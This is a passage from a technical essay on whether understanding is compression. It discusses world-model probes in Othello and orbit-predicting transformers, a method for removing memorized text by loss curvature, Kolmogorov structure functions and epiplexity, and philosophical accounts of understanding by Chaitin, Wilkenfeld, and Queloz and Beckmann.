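4. Check how often the network gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same position, and different labels to sequences that lead to different ones.

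The last step produces two scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose most likely next move was always legal scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, so predicting moves doesn't in itself cause the weakness.

On Othello, 99.9% of the transformer's top predictions were legal, but it scored only 0.70 on the probe for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved the first score and had lowered the second. Much of the confusion was between boards with the same legal moves. The score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when their legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to output the whole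 board. Even when it got some squares wrong, its board often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

This supports their view that next-move training favors learning "enough of" the board to find a legal move. But when they trained networks to report which color had more tiles, the transformer that had already learned from Othello games reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for one that started from scratch. The trained network must contain much usable information about the board, even though it doesn't consistently rely on the board when it has only 100 examples.

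### Predicting orbits without a law of force

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed each planet would stay where it was.

In Newtonian mechanics, the motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, and the force between two of them is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The network did poorly on the inductive bias probe when the new tasks were simple functions of these quantities. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the strength of the force. Only the distance changed along an orbit, and the training data included two known forces from each test orbit, so the network did not have to infer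 the masses separately.

They summarized the network's predictions by symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems they got five different laws, such as

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

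Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But a formula search can return almost anything when the predictions are poor, so the five formulas needn't correspond to five laws inside the network. The network's poor force predictions are better evidence that it hadn't organized what it learned around Newtonian force. It could still have learned some other compact rule, since Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them by a force.

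In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and 10 of its 450 force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other values were also poor. These models had been trained on plenty of physics text, so learning a law from text didn't ensure that they would apply it to unlabeled numbers. Newer models might do better.

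### Changing which law the network learns

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treating every bin as a separate word. The network started with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this in training. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to compute an accurate force.

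They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. To make the networks more tolerant of imperfect inputs, they added random noise to the earlier positions during training. They then varied how many earlier positions a network received.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method if the time step Δt is small:

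next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The acceleration comes from the force. Kepler's method needs more positions, because the network has to fit an ellipse to the orbit and then follow the curve. Liu and colleagues tested for both methods by measuring how well a linear formula could recover the quantities each method uses from the network's activations.

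| Positions the network sees | Fit for force (R²) | Fit for the ellipse (R²) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

The network that represented force precisely was therefore the worse predictor. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a whole ellipse is more robust to noise than calculating from the last two positions. In this experiment, choosing the network with the lower loss would have meant choosing the one that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, over the one that represented force, as Newton did.

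Liu and colleagues describe the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that has effectively memorized its training data. That seems too harsh, because an ellipse is a compact rule that covers every orbit in the data. Newton's law is more general, since it also applies to bodies that don't follow ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data.

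The evidence for the Newtonian network also has a gap. Rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration as a simple combination of three positions, so one could recover the force fairly well from a network that represented only positions. Liu and colleagues didn't change the internal force to see whether the predictions changed with it. The sun also had the same mass in all of their orbits. If its mass varied, two positions would no longer be enough to work out the acceleration.

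### Weights that many inputs share

Each of these studies examines one task. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separates the weights of a language model, OLMo-2 7B, by how widely the model uses them. It does this with curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the loss rises very sharply in some directions, because a small change can destroy the stored text. Those directions differ between passages, so they look almost flat when averaged over a large sample of text, while directions that many inputs depend on remain curved.

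Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest components from some of the weight matrices in three layers. Before the edit, the model could continue nearly all of a set of memorized training passages word for word, but afterwards it could continue 3.4% of them. Its loss on general text rose by about 0.26 bits per token, and the effect on other tasks varied widely.

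| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edit damaged only the final addition. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, mostly survived, but accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78% from its original level.

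The arithmetic result could mean that the model memorized many sums, relied on many narrow heuristics, or used a compact rule only for arithmetic. Sums are rare in ordinary text, so even a perfect addition circuit could look flat when averaged over that text. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may contain delicate structure for arithmetic. Their method therefore separates widely used weights from rarely used ones, and a rule can be in either group.

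The results show that one model can depend on very different kinds of components for different tasks, as Beckmann and Queloz expect. They recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a particular task instead of placing language models as a class somewhere between memorizing and understanding.

### Asking a model to write the rule

A model that adds by many partial rules may still be able to write down the formula for addition. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing this second ability by giving a model a sequence of data and prompting it for the shortest program that prints the sequence. For the list of 12,769 sums modulo 113, a good answer would be a short program built around (a+b)%113.

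Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, no model can get a perfect score on all possible data, but the test has practical advantages. The supply of new sequences is almost unlimited, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and existing compression programs provide strong baselines. Yoran and colleagues reported in March 2025 that code-writing models struggled, although models they trained specifically for the task compressed synthetic sequences better than earlier methods. Models have since become much better at programming, so those results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

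A high score would show that a model can find a short description of the data, but the model might still use a different procedure to predict such data directly. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 when it added, but the trace of its addition showed a different procedure.

### When partial rules add up to one rule

One reply to these findings is that the partial rules may be pieces of a single rule that is visible only in a less detailed description. The school method of addition needs a table of 100 digit sums and a procedure for carrying, but people regard it as one method. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer trained to add multi-digit numbers handles the digits in parallel and uses different algorithms for different positions. That looks like several mechanisms at the level of digits but one addition procedure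 at the level of whole numbers.

If correct answers are enough to show that a model has the coarser rule, the reply applies to every accurate model, and the compact-rule reading becomes the same as the predictive one. For the coarser rule to describe the mechanism, it should also predict what happens when researchers change an intermediate result, and it should cover new cases without needing a new part for each one.

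The shared addition neurons in Llama 3.1 do well by this standard. Replacing the internal sum changes the answer as expected for addition, and the same neurons work for both months and ordinary numbers. The last-digit features in Claude also cover many new cases, because final digits of 6 and 9 combine the same way in any pair of numbers. The range neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found are less promising. A neuron that favors answers from 150 to 180 doesn't help with answers near 1,500, so extending the method to larger numbers would take more neurons.

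The Othello network falls in between. It uses a board state that can explain its legal moves, but knowing that it tracks the board is a poor guide to how it generalizes from new examples. Newton's law fails as a coarser description of the orbit network, while nobody has ruled out Kepler's laws. Partial rules can thus amount to a compact rule in one model but not in another, and researchers can tell only by intervening on the model or giving it a new task.

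### What researchers may have missed

Another reply is that the models have a compact rule that the researchers failed to find. The history of the arithmetic studies gives this some support. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by patterns that people can recognize, and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. Later work on the same or closely related models found helices and then a small set of shared neurons. Goodfire says its researchers wouldn't have discovered the shared mechanism without earlier work on how models represent numbers as circles. Someone who didn't know about the circles could easily have described the same neurons as separate heuristics.

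How a model reads numbers may also matter. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas the school method depends on handling each digit separately. They note that a model that reads one digit at a time might use a different mechanism.

Behavioral tests, such as the inductive bias probe, do not require researchers to recognize a mechanism from a network's neurons, but researchers must still choose which rule to test for. A network that fits ellipses will look disorganized to someone who tests only for Newtonian force. A network may also use a rule in its original task but fail to apply it after further training on a small new data set.

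So a failure to find a rule is weak evidence that there isn't one. The evidence that partial rules contribute to the answers is stronger, because removing particular neurons reduced accuracy most on the problems the researchers had predicted. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer left almost no correct answers, so a separate addition circuit probably could not have produced them by itself. If Pythia does have a compact rule for addition, it probably depends on many of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues classified as heuristics.

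## Short rules that are expensive to run

A network may also fail to use the shortest rule behind its data because that rule takes too long to run. A program that plays chess perfectly can be very short, because it needs only the rules, which fit in a few hundred bytes, and an instruction to search every continuation to the end of the game. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so nobody can use it. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. The network takes far more bits to store than the perfect program, but it can choose a move in a reasonable time.

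The rule (a+b)%113 is both short and quick to run, so it doesn't show this trade-off. How a time limit changes the best model is easier to see if we separate the part of a description that specifies a pattern from the part that records noise.

### Splitting a description into structure and noise

In 1973, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a way to do this for a single string x. A model, in this scheme, is a set S of strings that includes x. The sender describes the set, which takes K(S) bits (K stands for Kolmogorov complexity), and then gives the position of x in a list of the set's members, which takes log₂|S| bits. This is a two-part code with L(M) = K(S) and L(D|M) = log₂|S|. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the shortest possible second part when the model has at most α bits:

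h(α) = the smallest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

Suppose x is 01 repeated 5,000 times. A few bits can describe a set containing only this string, so h falls to zero almost at once. If x instead records 10,000 fair coin tosses, the natural model is the set of all 10,000-bit strings. That set is also easy to describe, but identifying x within it takes 10,000 bits.

The earlier example of an imperfect pattern, a string in which a fifth of the symbols are 1s, has both structure and noise. The table lists four models of it and omits small constants.

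| Model | Model length | Data length given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000-bit strings | about 0 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| All strings with exactly 2,000 1s | 13 bits | 7,213 bits | 7,226 bits |
| A part of that set, fixed by 1,000 more bits | 1,013 bits | 6,213 bits | 7,226 bits |
| This string alone | 7,226 bits | 0 bits | 7,226 bits |

Three of the four models reach the same minimal total. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a similar example, a string for which the set of strings with the same number of 1s and the set containing only the string itself are both optimal. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi explain how to find the models in between. Once a set gives the minimal total, one can split it in half and keep the half that contains x. Each split adds about one bit to the model's description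 and removes about one bit from the description of the data given the model. The total stays the same up to a small logarithmic term, while the model describes more and more of the noise.

The minimal total therefore doesn't determine the model. The 13-bit model describes the only pattern in the string, and the 7,226-bit model is a copy of the string. People usually choose the shortest model that reaches the minimum. Moshe Koppel, who used programs in place of sets, called the length of this model the string's sophistication. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Koppel's explanation that a random string has high complexity but low sophistication, because it has no structure to describe. The repeated 01 also has low sophistication, but its whole description is short.

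Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that the structure function h(α) is, up to a logarithmic term, the lowest total loss that any predictor of at most α bits can achieve on the string. Minimizing loss alone would therefore select the last model in the table, which has memorized everything. They also prove that the curve can have almost any shape. For some strings, the loss stays high until the model reaches a certain length, and then a few more bits make it drop sharply.

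### Why the running time has to count

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program runs, and without a limit much of the structure disappears. Finzi and colleagues give the example of two fluids mixing. A short program with suitable random starting data could reproduce the complicated-looking swirls if it had enough time. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) proves more generally that a string has a flat structure function if it carries little information about which computer programs eventually halt, a question no program can answer in every case. For such a string, a very short model already gives nearly the shortest total description. The paper concludes that the unrestricted theory doesn't study strings from the physical world, and that two-part codes need restrictions like those in MDL.

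Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work. Koppel's definition requires the model to be a program that halts on every input. This rules out using a general interpreter as the model and putting all the content in the data part, since an interpreter runs forever on some inputs. But with a time limit, one can add a timer to the interpreter so that it always halts. The same short program can then serve as the model for every string, so every string has almost no sophistication.

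A second problem comes from pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random key into a long string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit key into 10,000 bits. The generator and the key together are a short, fast program, so the string counts as simple even with a time limit. But someone who doesn't know the key can't predict the string. Trying all the keys at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

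### The definition of epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues avoid both problems by defining structure for a source of data, such as a generator with a random key, instead of for one string. They consider every program P that can assign a probability to any possible data and generate samples, each within T steps. The best program P* is the one that minimizes

|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the average is over the data X that the source produces. If several programs tie, the shortest one counts. The two parts of the total then have separate names:

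epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = the average of log₂ 1/P*(X).

Fair coin tosses and a simple repeating pattern both have low epiplexity, but the tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about one bit per toss, while the pattern has almost none. Raising the time limit can't lengthen the shortest total description, because all the earlier programs are still available, but it can change how that total divides between model and data.

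Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data have almost no epiplexity. Let a generator stretch a random key into n bits, and let ε be the tiny advantage with which an efficient test can tell its output from random bits. For any observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length),

H > n − 2 − nε and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. The proof has three steps:

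1. A short program can treat all n-bit strings as equally likely. This gives a total of about n bits, so the best total is no longer than that.
2. A program that usually saved many bits on the generator's output would also be a test for it. Any program can save t bits on at most a fraction 2^−t of all strings, so it would rarely save much on truly random ones.
3. The generator is secure, so no efficient test works. The data part must therefore take nearly n bits, which leaves almost nothing for the model.

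By contrast, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most the length of the key. The theorem assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that secure generators exist. Under a related assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows without limit, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth in the length of the data. The evidence that real data contain a lot of epiplexity comes from measurements using the prequential and requential estimates described earlier.

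### Three rules of eight bits

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so a rule lists eight next values and takes eight bits. The rule's number, from 0 to 255, is those bits read in binary.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for a data set with 100 million output tokens.

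| Rule | Effect on the row | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | regular, repeating | falls quickly and levels off | low | low |
| 30 | apparently random | hardly falls | high | low |
| 54 | patterns that move and interact | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

Rule 15 is easy because it has a shortcut. Each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's value, so after 48 steps the values have flipped back and the row has moved 48 places to the right. A network can copy each cell from 48 places to the left instead of simulating the steps. The networks found no useful shortcut for rule 30 and only partial ones for rule 54, though larger networks with more training found more of these. All three rules are equally short, so the length of a rule doesn't determine how much a predictor can usefully store.

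Treating these numbers as epiplexity in the strict sense is a problem, because an ordinary program could predict every final row with certainty within the same time limit. Simulating 64 cells for 48 steps takes only 3,072 look-ups in an eight-entry table, which is less arithmetic than even the smallest of these transformers uses on one row. By the definition, all three data sets would therefore have almost no epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy.

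The networks were at a disadvantage because the 48 steps must happen one after another, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers, at most nine in this experiment. Finzi and colleagues list using a single architecture as a source of error, but they expect such errors to leave most comparisons between data sets unchanged. They also note that one could restrict the definition to models that a given training method can reach. Under that restricted definition, the experiment is good evidence that equally short rules can give a transformer very different amounts to learn.

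### Tracking gliders instead of simulating every cell

The same trade-off appears in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. This short rule produces stable blocks, oscillating patterns, and gliders, which are groups of five live cells that travel diagonally.

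A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, a predictor that uses this fact can place it 4,000 steps ahead by moving it 1,000 cells, without updating the whole grid 4,000 times. But the best program is longer when it has less time to run, because it has to store how to recognize a glider, how fast it moves, what happens when it hits something, and similar facts about other patterns.

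Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence by comparing two observers, one with much more computing time than the other. A process is epiplexity-emergent if both observers find about the same amount of structure in a single step, but over many steps the one with less time needs a longer model, and the difference in length grows without limit as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

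The test of this idea used rule 54, this time over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others wrote out every fourth row along the way, which gave them more sequential steps but required more computation. At low compute budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total length, and its estimated epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, writing out the rows became the better method, and both the total length and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly.

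Finzi and colleagues think the networks that wrote out the rows had probably learned to simulate the rule, while the others relied on patterns such as gliders and their collisions. This is plausible, but the evidence is code lengths, not an analysis of the networks' steps. They also consider the sudden drop unusual. Simulating natural data from basic physical laws would take so much computing that they expect larger budgets to reveal more structure, not less.

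### Steps that the data source never takes

A predictor may also need methods that played no part in producing the data. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and write the clues to fit, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues.

A small experiment uses sequences made from eight different symbols. A random table gives the probability of each symbol following each other symbol, and a simple program uses the table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. A network is given the table with some of the probabilities missing, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it must use the probabilities it has and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program that generated the data does no estimating. When part of the table was missing, the networks reached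 the loss that requires both using the given probabilities and estimating the rest, and their epiplexity was higher than when the table was complete or entirely missing.

A harder version of the task hid up to five of the 32 starting cells of a rule 30 automaton and required predicting the row four steps later. Each hidden cell increased the epiplexity, and the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

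*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025) gives a similar example from mathematics. A short program can list every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts, by generating all possible strings and testing each one. A predictor with limited time can't do this, so it would probably do better with a longer program that stores the structures mathematicians use most often.

### The same chess games in two orders

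The order of the data matters for the same reason. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, the product is easy to predict. If the product comes first, predicting the primes means factoring it. Shannon entropy is the same in both orders, but a predictor with limited time needs more bits when the product comes first.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained one set of networks on the moves of each game followed by the final board, and another on the final board followed by the moves. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, while guessing the moves from the board requires inferring how the game could have reached that position. The board-first order gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. With little compute, the two orders gave similar results, perhaps because the networks had learned only surface patterns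 common to both.

They then trained 10-million-parameter networks of each kind further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The networks did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles. The board-first network, despite its worse loss, was significantly more accurate at judging how far ahead one side was, with nine possible answers. Finzi and colleagues argue that inferring the moves forced it to represent the board in more detail.

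A familiar format could explain part of this result more simply. Each example in the judging task gives a board and then asks for an answer, which matches the format of the board-first games. The other network had always seen the board at the end and had never had to predict anything from it. The puzzles consist of moves, and there the board-first network had no advantage. The experiment shows that lower loss needn't mean better transfer, but it doesn't separate the effect of more structure from that of a familiar format.

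### Which data leave the most in the model

If structure transfers between tasks, epiplexity might help explain why training on text is useful for so many other tasks. Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. Even for text, epiplexity was only a tiny fraction of the total information.

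They also derived a formula for larger data sets from published scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. If networks can be as large as one likes, the epiplexity of a data set with D tokens approaches

S = β/(1−β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

where β and D₀ are constants fitted to each kind of data. The formula gives natural-log units, which are about 1.44 bits each. For a trillion tokens of text, the published constants give about 90 billion bits, or 11 GB. For a trillion tokens of 32 × 32 images, they give about 5 billion bits. These figures come from the prequential estimate, which is usually several times longer than the requential one, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes.

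Other evidence comes from Adaptive Data Optimization, a method for choosing training data that favors parts of a data set on which the loss is falling quickly. In an earlier experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way did better on a set of seven tasks than one trained on the ordinary mixture. Finzi and colleagues calculated that the selected data also had higher epiplexity, although the method wasn't designed to increase it.

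Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to raise epiplexity directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In one setting, they predicted how much epiplexity each kind of text would add and adjusted the training mixture accordingly. In another, they rewarded a generator for synthetic data that increased a learner's epiplexity. In both, higher epiplexity predicted better performance on other tasks, with or without further training. This is stronger support than the chess experiment because they raised epiplexity on purpose and in two ways.

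Finzi and colleagues emphasize that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. A network can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task it is later used for.

### Compact rules in a large model

Compactness can still be desirable even if models that store more structure transfer more widely. MDL prefers shorter models of the same data, while epiplexity compares data sets by the length of each one's best model, which is why Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity the dual of MDL. A high value means that the data contained a lot worth learning, so padding a model with useless bits wouldn't help.

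Epiplexity also doesn't measure how a model is organized. If a data set repeats the 1,000 yes-or-no questions with coin-toss answers many times, the best model stores all the answers, so the epiplexity is about 1,000 bits. This is far more than the 72 bits for (a+b)%113, even though the stored answers follow no rule. A long model may contain many compact rules, many unconnected facts or a mixture.

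The results therefore count against equating "compact" with "small", but they are consistent with the compact-rule reading, which doesn't require the whole model to be short. For example, "gliders move one cell diagonally every four steps" is a compact rule because it covers every undisturbed glider on the grid. A predictor with a hundred such rules is much longer than the Game of Life's own rule, but each of its rules can be short and apply to many cases. The results would conflict with the compact-rule reading only if understanding required using the shortest rule behind the data, which a predictor with limited time may be unable to run.

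The experiments don't confirm that models learn compact rules either. Finzi and colleagues suggest that models transfer well because they reuse circuits they have already learned. But the experiments measured code lengths and task scores, and a model that uses many narrow heuristics could get the same results as one that uses a few general rules.

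## What each account of understanding means by compression

Whether these results count for or against the idea that understanding is compression depends on which version of the idea is meant. Mathematicians, AI researchers and philosophers have all defended one, but they disagree about what has to be short.

### Programs shorter than the data

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin gave the idea its best-known wording in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, where he wrote that "comprehension is compression". Chaitin treats a scientific theory as a computer program whose output is the experimental data. His argument starts with Leibniz, who noticed that for any finite set of points, even points chosen at random, there is an equation whose curve passes through them all. For random points, that equation is extremely complicated. In 1932 Hermann Weyl concluded that the concept of a law becomes empty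 if laws may be as complicated as one likes, and asked how to measure their complexity. Chaitin measures it by the length of the program in bits. In *The Halting Probability Omega*, he adds that a theory is valuable only if it is much shorter than the data it computes.

The total-length reading measures compression by the length of a program that reproduces the data. Anything the program's general rules don't cover must also be written into it, so its length corresponds to L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the length of the rules and L(D|M) is the length of what they don't cover. For addition modulo 113, a lookup table fails to compress the data because it is as long as the answers.

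Chaitin's condition doesn't require a compact rule, though. By the earlier estimate, the neurons that some language models use for addition amount to a program of about 100,000 bits, and a table of the same sums takes 5 million bits. If the model gets one sum in twenty wrong, listing the corrections adds about 700,000 bits. The total of about 800,000 bits is still much shorter than the table, so a bag of heuristics can be a theory in Chaitin's sense.

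On Ilya Sutskever's view, a network that predicts the next word well enough has to learn the rules of the world the text describes. His example is a mystery reader who has to reason from the clues. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) quotes his description of text as a "projection of the world onto text". In a 2023 talk, he said that anyone who compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".

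Sutskever wants the loss to be small, so he is using the predictive sense of compression. He also conjectures that only a model that has found what produced the text can reach a very low loss. His remarks leave open whether "compress" refers to the loss of the finished model or to the total length of a prequential code. They also leave open whether the "secrets" are a few compact rules or a great many partial ones.

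Queloz and Beckmann also credit Marcus Hutter with the idea that good enough compression leads to understanding. The Hutter Prize uses the total-length reading of compression. It adds the size of the decompression program to that of the compressed file, so an entry full of special cases can win if the total is small enough.

### Counting assumptions instead of bits

Unificationist philosophers of science had already linked understanding to economy in explanation. Queloz and Beckmann name Michael Friedman (1974), Philip Kitcher (1981), and Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert (1994), and summarize the last two as arguing that understanding reduces the number of independent assumptions needed to explain a body of phenomena. Freeborn (2026) explains Kitcher's version in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*: scientists derive descriptions of many phenomena from the same few patterns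 of argument, which leaves fewer facts to accept without explanation. For example, Newton's laws describe the motion of both cannonballs and planets.

Unificationism is the closest of the older philosophical views to the compact-rule reading, since it requires one pattern to cover many cases. But the patterns belong to the arguments scientists give, and unificationists count assumptions or patterns rather than bits. These counts can differ because two short assumptions can take fewer bits than one long one.

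Paul Humphreys (1993) used an example from logic to show that having fewer basic parts needn't bring more understanding. The Sheffer stroke, written ↑, means "not both" and can replace all the usual connectives, such as "and", "or" and "if". In 1917 Jean Nicod reduced the axioms of propositional logic to one formula that uses only the stroke. The system has the fewest possible basic parts, but people find it very hard to use. "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and "A if and only if B" grows from 3 symbols to 23, not counting brackets.

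Queloz and Beckmann argue that description length gives the right result here, because the shorter list of connectives makes every piece of reasoning longer. This is only partly convincing, because a code could define the usual connectives once in terms of the stroke and then reuse them, adding only a small, fixed number of bits. The example shows that the number of basic parts is a poor measure of economy, but it is weaker evidence about the number of bits. Queloz and Beckmann also point out that for someone studying logic itself, discovering that one connective is enough is a real advance in understanding.

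### Which parts of the description count

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* explicitly brought description length into the philosophy of understanding. On its definition, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more information of a useful kind about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description. The representation the person keeps in mind has to be short, but the information generated from it can be any length.

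His main example is a long proof about a system of logic. A fellow student once memorized such a proof word for word for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. An experienced logician needs to remember much less to produce the same proof, because they can work out the steps from the overall strategy and the rules of the system.

Wilkenfeld uses the two-part code, so the length includes both general hypotheses and particular facts. It is less clear whether the length also includes the mental process that turns them into new information. If it didn't, someone could put all the content in that process and leave it uncounted, just as one can hide data in a decoder. Wilkenfeld probably means to count the process, since he criticizes an earlier theory for attributing understanding to a person whose method of correcting a proof is more complicated than the proof.

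On either interpretation, Wilkenfeld's account is a total-length account rather than a compact-rule one. He describes his own grasp of logic as some basic facts plus "a bunch of rules, heuristics, and hypotheses". On his account, memorizing answers doesn't rule out understanding. For example, he knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but can also derive it by repeated addition.

Wilkenfeld excludes some kinds of compression. A person could notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, remember a quick rule for that run, and memorize everything else. This would shorten the description without helping the person understand the proof. He answers that people wouldn't store a proof that way, and his account is about people. A file compressor would store it that way, so his answer can't simply be extended to machines.

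Another difficult case involves 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. Wilkenfeld concedes that if one cares only about those points, a polynomial of degree ten gives more understanding than the quadratic with a list of its 22 errors. He thinks the quadratic is better only for understanding how the data fit into the wider world. He may be conceding too much, because a polynomial of degree ten has 11 coefficients and will usually miss some of the points, so it will need a list of errors too. A polynomial of degree 21 can pass through all the points, but it has 22 coefficients, as many as there are points. Once coefficients and errors are both counted, the quadratic may well give the shorter description even of these data.

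Zhang and Liu (2025), in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, apply a similar standard to neural networks. They argue that a network trained end to end, with all its layers adjusted together to reduce predictive loss, can't understand what it learns, because nobody has designed such training to minimize description length. They propose an alternative called the Spectrum VAE. It is a kind of autoencoder: an encoder turns each item of data into a list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the item from the list. Each number is either zero or between two fixed limits, and the positions that aren't zero form a "spiking pattern". The description length is

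log₂(N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₘ),

where m is the number of patterns that occur, and each N is the number of different settings a pattern needs to keep the rebuilt items within an allowed error. Four patterns with eight settings each give log₂ 32, or 5 bits. Zhang and Liu argue that minimizing this length leaves as few patterns as possible, each standing for one recognizable class of data. But two patterns with 16 settings each also give 5 bits, so the formula alone doesn't favor fewer patterns. They add a separate condition that a few patterns must cover the training data.

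The formula also leaves out the reconstruction errors, and it leaves out the network's weights on the grounds that they become negligible with enough data. It counts only the bits needed to send one item to a receiver who already has the decoder, which is closer to L(D|M) than to the full total. For example, if the items are complete sums modulo 113, with both numbers and the answer, picking out one of the 12,769 sums takes about 13.6 bits, whether the decoder looks up the answer or calculates it. Zhang and Liu endorse the total-length reading in principle, but their formula can't penalize a lookup table.

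Zhang and Liu correctly criticize ordinary training for using an objective with no term for the length of the model. But networks trained this way can still compress well, as Blier and Ollivier showed by obtaining short prequential codes from them. Zhang and Liu's paper is purely theoretical.

### Shortening the data and shortening the model

Queloz and Beckmann say that someone understands a domain if and only if they have a structure-sensitive mental model that helps them predict and compress data from it. Such a model preserves the relations between the parts of the domain, so it can still produce good answers when circumstances change. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish understanding, which is having the model, from compression, which is a consequence of having it because there is no need to store what one can predict.

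They describe the formation of such models as an attempt to minimize

L(D|M) + λL(M).

Ideally D would be future data, but learners have to use past data. Reducing the first term is data compression, and reducing the second is model compression. The number λ sets how much a short model matters. At λ = 1 the formula is ordinary MDL. A physicist looking for a unifying law might set λ higher, and an ethnographer interested in the details of one culture might set it lower.

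The clerk's copy of the addition table, with its 100 errors, shows the effect of λ. At λ = 1, the rule with its exceptions does much better than the lookup table, as before. At λ = 0.01, the lookup table does better, because its 87,000 bits count as only 870, while the exceptions to the rule still count as about 2,000. The two are equal when λ is roughly 0.02. If the future data are correct sums, the rule does better at any λ, because the lookup table repeats the clerk's mistakes.

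Setting λ to zero gives the predictive reading, and setting it to one gives the total-length reading. No value gives the compact-rule reading, because λ only multiplies a bit count.

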